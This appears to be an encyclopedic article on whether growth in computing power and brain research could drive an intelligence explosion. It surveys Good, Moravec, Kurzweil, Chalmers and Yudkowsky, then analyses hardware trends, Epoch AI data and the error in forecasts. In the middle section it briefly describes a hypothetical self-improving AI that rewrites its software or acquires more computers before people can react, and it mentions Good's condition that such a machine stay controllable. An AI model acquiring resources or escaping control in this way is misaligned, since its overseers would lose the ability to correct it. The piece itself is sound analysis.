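# Growth in computing power and brain research as drivers of an intelligence explosion

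## The argument from computing power and brain research to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far-superhuman AI, caused by AI systems improving AI. Writers have discussed the possibility since the early 1960s, and many have tied it to the steady doubling of computing power and the improvement of tools for studying the brain. On this view, faster computers and better knowledge of brains will produce human-level AI, meaning AI that matches humans in virtually all domains of interest. Human-level AI will then take over designing its successors, which will soon surpass human ability.

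As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People would not need to invent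 anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He considered it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Good's threshold is well above human-level AI, and he relied on a guess about cost to argue that engineers could get from one to the other. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the money. Good (1962) had already described a similar progression, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then to one with that of the baby Newton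 for a small percentage more. The makers then teach this machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Much of the later dispute is about whether going beyond human ability would really cost so little extra.

Good's 1965 paper discusses both brain research and computing power. Good wrote that designers would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He devoted much of the paper to a theory of memory and meaning adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that groups of neurons act together as "cell assemblies". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement. He also expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but he doubted that speed would be enough, because billions of neurons in the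 brain work in parallel. He estimated that simulating them all would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. Good presented his date for the first ultraintelligent machine as an opinion, while later writers based theirs on the growth curve of computing power.

### Doubling times and FLOP

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year has a fixed doubling time, which is how long it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is

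T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

and over t years it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Computing power that rises 41% a year (g = 0.41) doubles about every two years, so in a decade it grows 2^5, or 32 times. With a doubling time of one year it would grow 2^10, or 1,024 times, in the same decade. Forecasts that run for several decades are very sensitive to this number.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) uses the story of the inventor of chess to explain why exponential growth surprises people. The inventor asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares, half the board, the total is about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. The full board holds 18 million trillion. By Kurzweil's count, computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, so computing had just entered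 the second half of the board.

Computing is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. Forecasters usually compare computers with brains by speed, in FLOP/s, but they measure the computing used to train an AI model by the total, in FLOP. Older texts often give speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which is a related but not identical measure.

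### Forecasts from hardware trends

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was among the first to treat computing power as the main variable in AI progress. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that this view went against the field's orthodoxy in the 1970s. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were sufficient and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s.

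The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over the direction of progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he based his forecast largely on the steady improvement in hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and possible routes to the software, and made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

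Kurzweil (2005) gave brain research as much weight as computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the power of information technology and the resolution of brain scanning were both doubling about every year. He expected the two together to supply the hardware and software for a machine able to pass as human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. Such machines, he wrote, would then redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle.

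David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, took the explosion seriously and rejected this way of dating it. For Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the biggest bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and hardware extrapolation was therefore a poor guide. He also reported his sense that most neuroscientists found the dates for emulating a brain overoptimistic. His own estimate was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, with surprise if it came within three decades. (His threshold was lower than matching humans in virtually all domains: a system at least as intelligent as an average human.)

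### Accelerators and speed bumps

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recommends *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as a compact overview of the subject. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that exists because its members think an intelligence explosion is likely enough to prepare for. Muehlhauser and Salamon are nonetheless more cautious about trends than Kurzweil or Vinge. They do not assume that hardware sets the pace of software, or that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes. Rather than project a curve, they list factors that could hasten AI ("accelerators") and factors that could delay it ("speed bumps").

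| Factor | Effect on AI | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | Accelerator | Programs run faster and researchers can try more ideas |
| Better algorithms | Accelerator | A mathematical insight can cut the computing that a task needs |
| Massive datasets | Accelerator | Speech recognition and translation improved greatly with more examples |
| Progress in psychology and neuroscience | Accelerator | Ideas about how minds and brains work carry over into AI |
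| Accelerated science | Accelerator | The world gains more researchers, with better tools |
| Economic incentive | Accelerator | Employers want cheaper and more reliable machine workers |
| First-mover incentives | Accelerator | Governments and companies see an advantage in getting there first |
| An end to Moore's law | Speed bump | The growth of computing power may slow |
| Depletion of low-hanging fruit | Speed bump | Each discovery may take more effort than the one before |
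| Societal collapse | Speed bump | A disaster could stall science |
| Disinclination | Speed bump | People may choose not to build AI, or may prevent others from doing so |

Muehlhauser and Salamon observe under "more hardware" that computing power had grown exponentially for at least four decades and that experts disagreed about how long this would last. They add that even slower growth would make computers far more powerful within a few decades. They say hardware does not produce machine intelligence by itself, but helps indirectly. More computing power speeds up existing brute-force methods and, where none exist, gives researchers a reason to invent them. Cheap machines also allow more experiments with algorithms, make it practical to collect and process huge datasets, and enlarge the industry that employs the researchers. Most of these effects depend on people having ideas, which is why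 the survey can treat hardware as an accelerator without accepting Moravec's claim that it determines how fast progress goes.

The entry on psychology and neuroscience offers less evidence. It cites two ideas that AI has successfully borrowed, neural networks from neuroscience and reinforcement learning from behaviourist psychology, and experts who expect the borrowing to continue and perhaps speed up. It gives no growth rate. Kurzweil gave one for scanning resolution, but resolution can double without anyone's understanding of the brain doubling.

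### Three claims that forecasters often run together

Kurzweil's argument contains three claims, about the doubling of computer power, brain scans, and machines that improve themselves. His list of principles presents them as stages of one process, but each claim could be true while the others are false.

One claim in the argument is that more computing power leads to human-level AI. Moravec's best evidence for it is that AI programs improved after a long stall in researchers' computing power ended. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) showed that from 1960 to 1990 the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets per machine fell as fast as computers got cheaper. After 1990 the available power rose into the hundreds of MIPS, and by 1997 programs were reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles across the country. This timing fits his thesis, but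 it would also fit if methods had been improving all along and needed only a minimum of hardware for the improvement to show, and Moravec himself credited a handful of good ideas for part of the progress in chess.

Chess also shows that doubling the input need not double the output. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line. This is evidence against the idea that exponential growth in hardware produces exponential growth in intelligence, at least on this scale. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that hardware leads to human-level AI, because linear progress still reaches the human level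 if it continues long enough, as it did in chess. Chalmers raises a harder problem for that claim, which is that more speed is of little use to researchers who have no suitable algorithm to run. Vinge partly conceded this in 1993, when he wrote that the software would probably take many false starts.

Another claim is that more knowledge of brains leads to human-level AI. Researchers could either copy a brain or learn from it how to design AI. Chalmers gives the argument for copying in three premises: the brain is a machine, people will before long have the capacity to emulate that machine, and an emulation that reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour would count as AI. Researchers could copy a brain without understanding intelligence, but they would need a detailed enough recording of it and a computer large enough to run the emulation, so this route depends on hardware as well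 as neuroscience. Good had the second route in mind, using the brain as a source of hints for a new design, and so did Kurzweil when he predicted a detailed understanding of every brain region by 2025. Better microscopes are direct evidence of progress towards copying a brain, while the relevant evidence for learning from it is whether findings about brains have changed how engineers build AI.

The remaining claim is that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion. It takes human-level AI as given, whether faster chips, brain scans or something else produced it. Chalmers splits the claim into two premises. The extension premise is that AI will soon be extended to AI more intelligent than any human. The amplification premise is that this will lead to AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers described the mechanism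 as each generation of intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers says the crux is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence has to yield a proportional increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a pile of uranium that may or may not sustain a chain reaction, and describes three possible outcomes. If each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work, an AI that reinvests its work in itself soon gets almost nothing back. If AI does research roughly as human civilisation does, growth speeds up gradually enough to give people some chance to react. If the returns are high, an AI could rewrite its own software or acquire more computers and become far more capable before anyone builds a new chip factory. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns, because it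 did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in intelligence. But engineers' search for better designs differs from natural selection's, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

Computing power can also matter at this point in the argument, because AIs could speed up their own hardware. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that human-level AIs design computer chips, and that chip speed doubles after every two years of work as the AIs experience it. Running on the new chips, they finish the next doubling in one calendar year, the one after in six months, and so on, so the infinite series takes four years in total. Physical limits would cut it short. Chalmers points out that these AIs get faster without becoming more intelligent, and that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each occur without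 the other.

Forethought, a research organisation, has more recently examined which inputs an explosion would need. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with hardware held constant. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares this with two broader cases. In one, AI has to improve chip technology as well as software, and in the other it has to improve chip production too. If software is enough, growth in computing power mainly affects when human-level AI arrives. In the two broader cases, it also affects how fast an explosion could go, because AI would have to keep improving chips, and perhaps their production, to sustain it.

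## How fast computing power is doubling and how far the trend can be projected

Claims about how fast computing power doubles can refer to several quantities. The number of transistors on a chip, the speed of the chip, the speed that a dollar buys and the amount of computation used to train one AI model have all grown roughly exponentially, but their doubling times range from about five months to two years. Over a decade, a doubling time of five months gives nearly 17-million-fold growth, while a doubling time of two years gives 32-fold growth.

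### Six quantities that double at different rates

Moore's law concerns transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. According to Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Moore thought a decade later that the pace had slowed and forecast a doubling every 18 months. The version commonly used today, which Farmer and Lafond (2015) adopt in *How predictable is technological progress?*, is a doubling every two years, or about 40% growth a year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, saw signs that even this pace was slowing.

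Adding transistors does not increase speed at a fixed rate. Nordhaus estimated that from 1982 to 2001, computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Coyle and Hampton found that after 2000, the performance of ordinary processors grew consistently more slowly than Moore's law.

Performance per chip is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and were first designed for video games. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential curves to data on 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, the dominant maker, released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years.

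Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI also tracks the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter. This has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. These sales add to the existing stock of chips, so the stock keeps growing even in a quarter when sales are flat.

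Epoch AI measures the computing capacity of the largest data centre in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000. Epoch AI based the estimate on ten record-setting data points. When it randomly perturbed the data to mimic measurement error, the yearly growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, with a central estimate of 3.3. It also expected growth to pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

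Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, has grown fastest. For the leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | about 1.4× | about 2 years, slowing | since the 1970s | Farmer and Lafond |
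| Performance per chip (Nvidia, 16-bit) | 1.62× | 1.43 years | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | 2024–2026 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

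The quantities near the top of the table depend mostly on engineering, while those near the bottom also depend on how much companies spend. Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap, so the relevant quantity for their question is price-performance.

### How Epoch AI measured price-performance

To build its series, Epoch AI combined sales and price data for 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 the analysts calculated

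price-performance = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chips. The result is an average across the dollars that buyers actually spent, so a chip that few people buy barely affects it. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. This keeps a chip from looking twice as good merely because it works on numbers half as long.

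On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 price-performance rose only 6% a year, because most buyers were still paying for the same chip, Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market. The three years of data therefore include only one change of generation, and the fitted rate depends on how much of the slow period before it is counted. A longer comparison gives some support for the fitted rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, which makes it about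 37 times as cost-effective. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years, though the estimate rests on only two chips.

The average can also move without any technical progress. Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, so a shift of spending from Nvidia to Google would raise the average. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI priced Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, but priced Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. The series also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach.

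### How number precision changes the result

A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits for accuracy, but neural networks can work with far fewer, and a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) counts 16-bit and 64-bit operations equally, so the measured progress of the same chips depends on the number format.

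Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. For 64-bit numbers it took between 2.05 and 3.79 years, depending on how many 64-bit circuits Nvidia put on the chip. Nvidia had shifted space on its chips to the number formats that AI customers want. In 2017 it added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together, at first only for 16-bit numbers. By 2025 its top chip, the B300, had so few 64-bit circuits that Del Sozzo and colleagues left it out of their 64-bit trend for leading chips.

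Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows how much a change of number format can inflate a trend. One version reports a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, a doubling every 0.8 years. It compares 16-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one, and the shorter format accounts for a factor of about four. It also counts a feature called sparsity, which doubles the theoretical speed when half the numbers are zero. Without these two factors the gain is about 130-fold, still a doubling roughly every 1.1 years. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, designers cannot keep shortening the numbers, so this part of the gain is a poor basis for projections.

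Prices rose too, by 14.8% a year across the Nvidia range, so performance per dollar improved more slowly than performance. Before adjusting for inflation, it grew 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% for 32-bit ones, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. No prices were found for about a third of the chips. The 32-bit figure nevertheless almost matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 2.46 years, based on 470 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021. The 16-bit rate is also close to Epoch AI's recent figure of 45% in unadjusted dollars. Two teams using different chips and weightings thus found doubling times of about two years for the hardware that AI uses, and the more recent data point to a slightly shorter one.

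### The record since the early twentieth century

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He set a speed of one as that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He measured early machines by how long they took to add and later ones by linking broader performance tests, then divided performance by the cost of owning and running the machine. By 2006 the price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion compared with manual work.

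Nearly all of this happened after the Second World War. Nordhaus found no statistically clear decline in the price of computing before 1945, although his data for those years are subject to large errors. The trend most likely broke in 1944. The cost per computation fell at 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and at 64% a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, so price-performance doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second (ln 2 divided by the rate).

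Coyle and Hampton extended the work to 2022 and found that progress had slowed. Their percentages are easy to misread because they are based on changes in base-10 logarithms. The 8.1% annual decline they report for GPUs is a change of 0.081 in the logarithm, which is an improvement of about 21% a year. The table converts both studies to the same terms.

| Period | Hardware | Doubling time of price-performance | Source |
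|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Manual work and calculators | No clear trend | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
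| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The 21-year doubling time for ordinary processors exaggerates the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton averaged four tests, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015, possibly because AI and similar work had increased demand for the chips that do well on that test. On the other three, the doubling time was about eight years. Their GPU figure covers 32-bit performance while Nvidia was adding hardware for 16-bit work, so it probably understates what AI developers gained.

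Even with these allowances, the doubling time has varied more than threefold since 1945, and it is now longer for AI chips than it was for ordinary computers around 1990. Kurzweil's figure of about one year was accurate for the two decades before he wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, but doubling has taken longer since then.

### How much of the growth in training compute is spending

The training compute of a model is the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys. Their yearly growth factors therefore multiply as well. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and price-performance 1.49 times, and

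3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the observed fivefold growth. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and give each factor a share. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so spending accounts for 1.25 / 1.65, or about three-quarters, of the growth.

If spending stayed flat, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. In five years it would rise about sevenfold, compared with more than 3,000-fold if the present trend continued.

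This arithmetic is rough because the fivefold growth is a trend since 2020, while the price-performance series starts in 2023. With the older doubling time of 2.46 years, price-performance would grow by a factor of 1.33 a year, the product would be 4.6 and the share of spending about 82%. Epoch AI's newer price-performance series also leaves out the gain from shorter number formats, which let developers get more operations from the same chip.

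Epoch AI's sales table allows a check with spending and price-performance measured over the same period, though it covers the whole AI chip market instead of single training runs. In constant dollars, quarterly spending on the chips in the table rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while price-performance rose by a factor of 2.5. Spending again contributed three-quarters of the growth, but most of the rise in spending came in 2023, when price-performance hardly changed. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending and price-performance each grew by a factor of about 2.5, so each contributed about half.

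The leading AI companies were still increasing their budgets faster than that in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Training compute is also growing faster than the supply of chips. The compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, while the new capacity sold grows 2.5-fold, so the run doubles each year relative to that capacity. This was possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. But a share can't double every year for long, and once it stops rising, training compute can grow no faster than the stock of chips unless the runs last longer.

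Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts of human-level AI on a trend in technology, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from investors' willingness to spend more. A forecaster who extends the fivefold trend is therefore mainly forecasting budgets.

### Testing how well technology trends predict

Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. Physical and economic causes could end them, and how well an exponential trend predicts later values is also a statistical question. Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of many technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer.

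They started from a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology changes at a constant percentage rate. The usual method is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of past costs and extend it. This treats every deviation as temporary, as if costs would soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a chip shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from the higher level. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus τ times its average yearly change over the past m years.

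The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the past average differs from the true drift. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ represents the accumulated shocks, which would remain even if the drift were estimated perfectly. The term τ²/m represents the effect of misjudging the drift, which grows with every year of the forecast. The factor in front accounts for estimating K from the same data, and the formula holds only if m is greater than 3.

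To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each point in the past, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which independent shocks do not. When Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year, with a carry-over parameter θ of 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones. Beyond about 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though the data there are sparse. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest history they could test on a reasonable number of technologies.

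This is good evidence that technology trends persist well enough to be useful, but the test somewhat overstates how well projecting them would work in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster partway through that history would not have known which technologies to drop.

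### A ten-year projection from three years of data and from fifty

Epoch AI's price-performance series covers about three years, which is too short for the formula above because three yearly changes give an almost worthless estimate of K. The comparison is possible with a K from another source, such as the 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors using 38 years of data. The squared error is then K² times (τ + τ²/m), and the factor in front of the formula drops out.

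Suppose price-performance has grown 49% a year, and one forecaster estimates this from three years of data and another from fifty. Both expect a 54-fold improvement over ten years. For the three-year series the bracket is 10 + 33.3, so uncertainty about the drift accounts for more than three-quarters of the squared error. For the fifty-year series the bracket is 10 + 2. The table gives ranges of two standard deviations either side of the central forecast, which should contain the outcome about 95% of the time if the model is right.

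| Assumption about shocks | Range from three years of data | Range from fifty years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.3-fold to 1,270-fold | 10-fold to 284-fold |
| Carry-over as in the 53 technologies (θ = 0.63) | 1.0-fold to 2,900-fold | 6-fold to 500-fold |

With realistic shocks, three years of data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement over the next decade to an improvement of nearly 3,000 times. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% a year is much narrower because it describes the fit of a line to twelve quarters, not the range of future outcomes. Using quarterly figures does not help much, because the estimated drift in a random walk depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them.

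Fifty years of data help only if the drift stays the same, and in Nordhaus's record it did not. Extending the previous decade's rate in 1975 would have predicted a roughly 38-fold improvement in price-performance by 1985, but the actual improvement was about ninefold. The same calculation in 1985 would have predicted another ninefold gain, but the actual gain was nearly 1,700-fold. With the transistor value of K, the second error is far outside the model's 95% range. Nordhaus's data are noisier than transistor prices, and he could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Even so, his record shows that a change in drift can produce larger errors than a random walk with constant drift allows for.

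There is also some doubt about what drives the trend. Under Moore's law, cost depends on time, whereas under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper on production costs, it depends on cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two laws across many technologies. In most cases the forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so past data give little reason to prefer one law over the other. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, price-performance would keep doubling every 1.7 years under Moore's law, but its growth would slow under Wright's law because cumulative production would take longer and longer to double. Training compute would then grow even more slowly under Wright's law than in the flat-spending calculation above.

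Farmer and Lafond studied the unit costs of 53 technologies and did not test trends in spending. Their results therefore support projections of price-performance, with wide margins of error, but not of training compute or the size of data centres, which also depend on spending.

### S-curves and successive technologies

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, and critics of Kurzweil think that computing must have one. The forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for two decades that technologies follow S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and finally level off. The standard form is the logistic curve:

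y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). While y is a tiny fraction of L, this is almost exactly k, and the curve looks like an exponential.

Exponential growth is hard to distinguish from growth that levels off at a ceiling until quite late. For example, suppose a technology starts out growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.40 a year, or about 49%. When it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it has only 3.3 doublings left, but its growth rate has dropped only to 0.36. If its yearly shocks are as large as those for transistors, ten years of data determine the rate to within about 0.08 either way, which is too imprecise to detect a drop of 0.04.

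According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's early work on milestones in the history of complexity. Modis believes that Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) gives Modis's ceiling for computers as 10^25 and Kurzweil's prediction as 10^50 or more. The gap is 83 doublings, which would take about 140 years at the present price-performance rate. Modis and Kurzweil could therefore hold these views and still agree about the next few decades.

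Modis tested the exponential trend against his list of 28 major events in the history of the universe, each marking a jump in complexity, with shrinking intervals between them. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that the trend would have produced five new milestones in the previous two decades, but none has appeared. Modis expects the next ones around 2033 and 2078. This counts against Kurzweil's broadest claims about accelerating history, but it depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone and has little bearing on the price of chips. Modis says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, and *Making AI Inevitable* argues that a belief that S-curves apply nearly everywhere needs as much justification as Kurzweil's belief in exponentials.

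Kurzweil does not deny that individual technologies level off. In 2001 he argued that each way of building computers follows its own S-curve and that a new one takes over when the old one is exhausted, so that growth continues across the series. He counted five: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He went further and claimed that the growth rate itself increases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that in 2003 he favoured a law of the form

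dA/dt = kA log(A)

where A is the level of technology. This produces doubly exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil thought that this pattern was already visible in the historical data.

Nordhaus's figures support the idea of successive technologies better than that of steady acceleration. He also lists a sequence of technologies, seven in his case, from manual calculation to the microprocessor, each overlapping with the next. But the growth rate jumps around 1944, declines until the 1980s and then jumps again, and the later studies show it falling after 2005. A doubly exponential curve fitted in 2001 would have predicted doubling times well under a year by now.

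The shift from ordinary processors to GPUs looks like another of the successions Kurzweil described. The price-performance of ordinary processors nearly stalled after 2015, while that of GPUs kept improving. How much users gained depended on how quickly they switched. When Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds of chip into one index, price-performance doubled every 16 years between 2015 and 2022 if they assumed slow adoption of GPUs, and every 3.6 years if they assumed fast adoption. GPUs suit only work that can be split into many parallel calculations. Neural networks can be split this way, so AI benefited from the shift more than computing in general did.

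A new computing technology may not arrive in time to sustain the trend, or be much better than the one it replaces. Electromechanical calculators replaced purely mechanical ones between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s, but Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell only about 1% a year over that period.

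## What limits further growth in computing power

If a shortage of electricity or money slowed chip purchases, AI's computing power would still grow as fast as chips got cheaper. A limit on how much chips can improve would stop that growth too. Engineers reached one such limit in the mid-2000s and found a way around it.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor that switches on every clock cycle uses power of roughly

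P = C V² f

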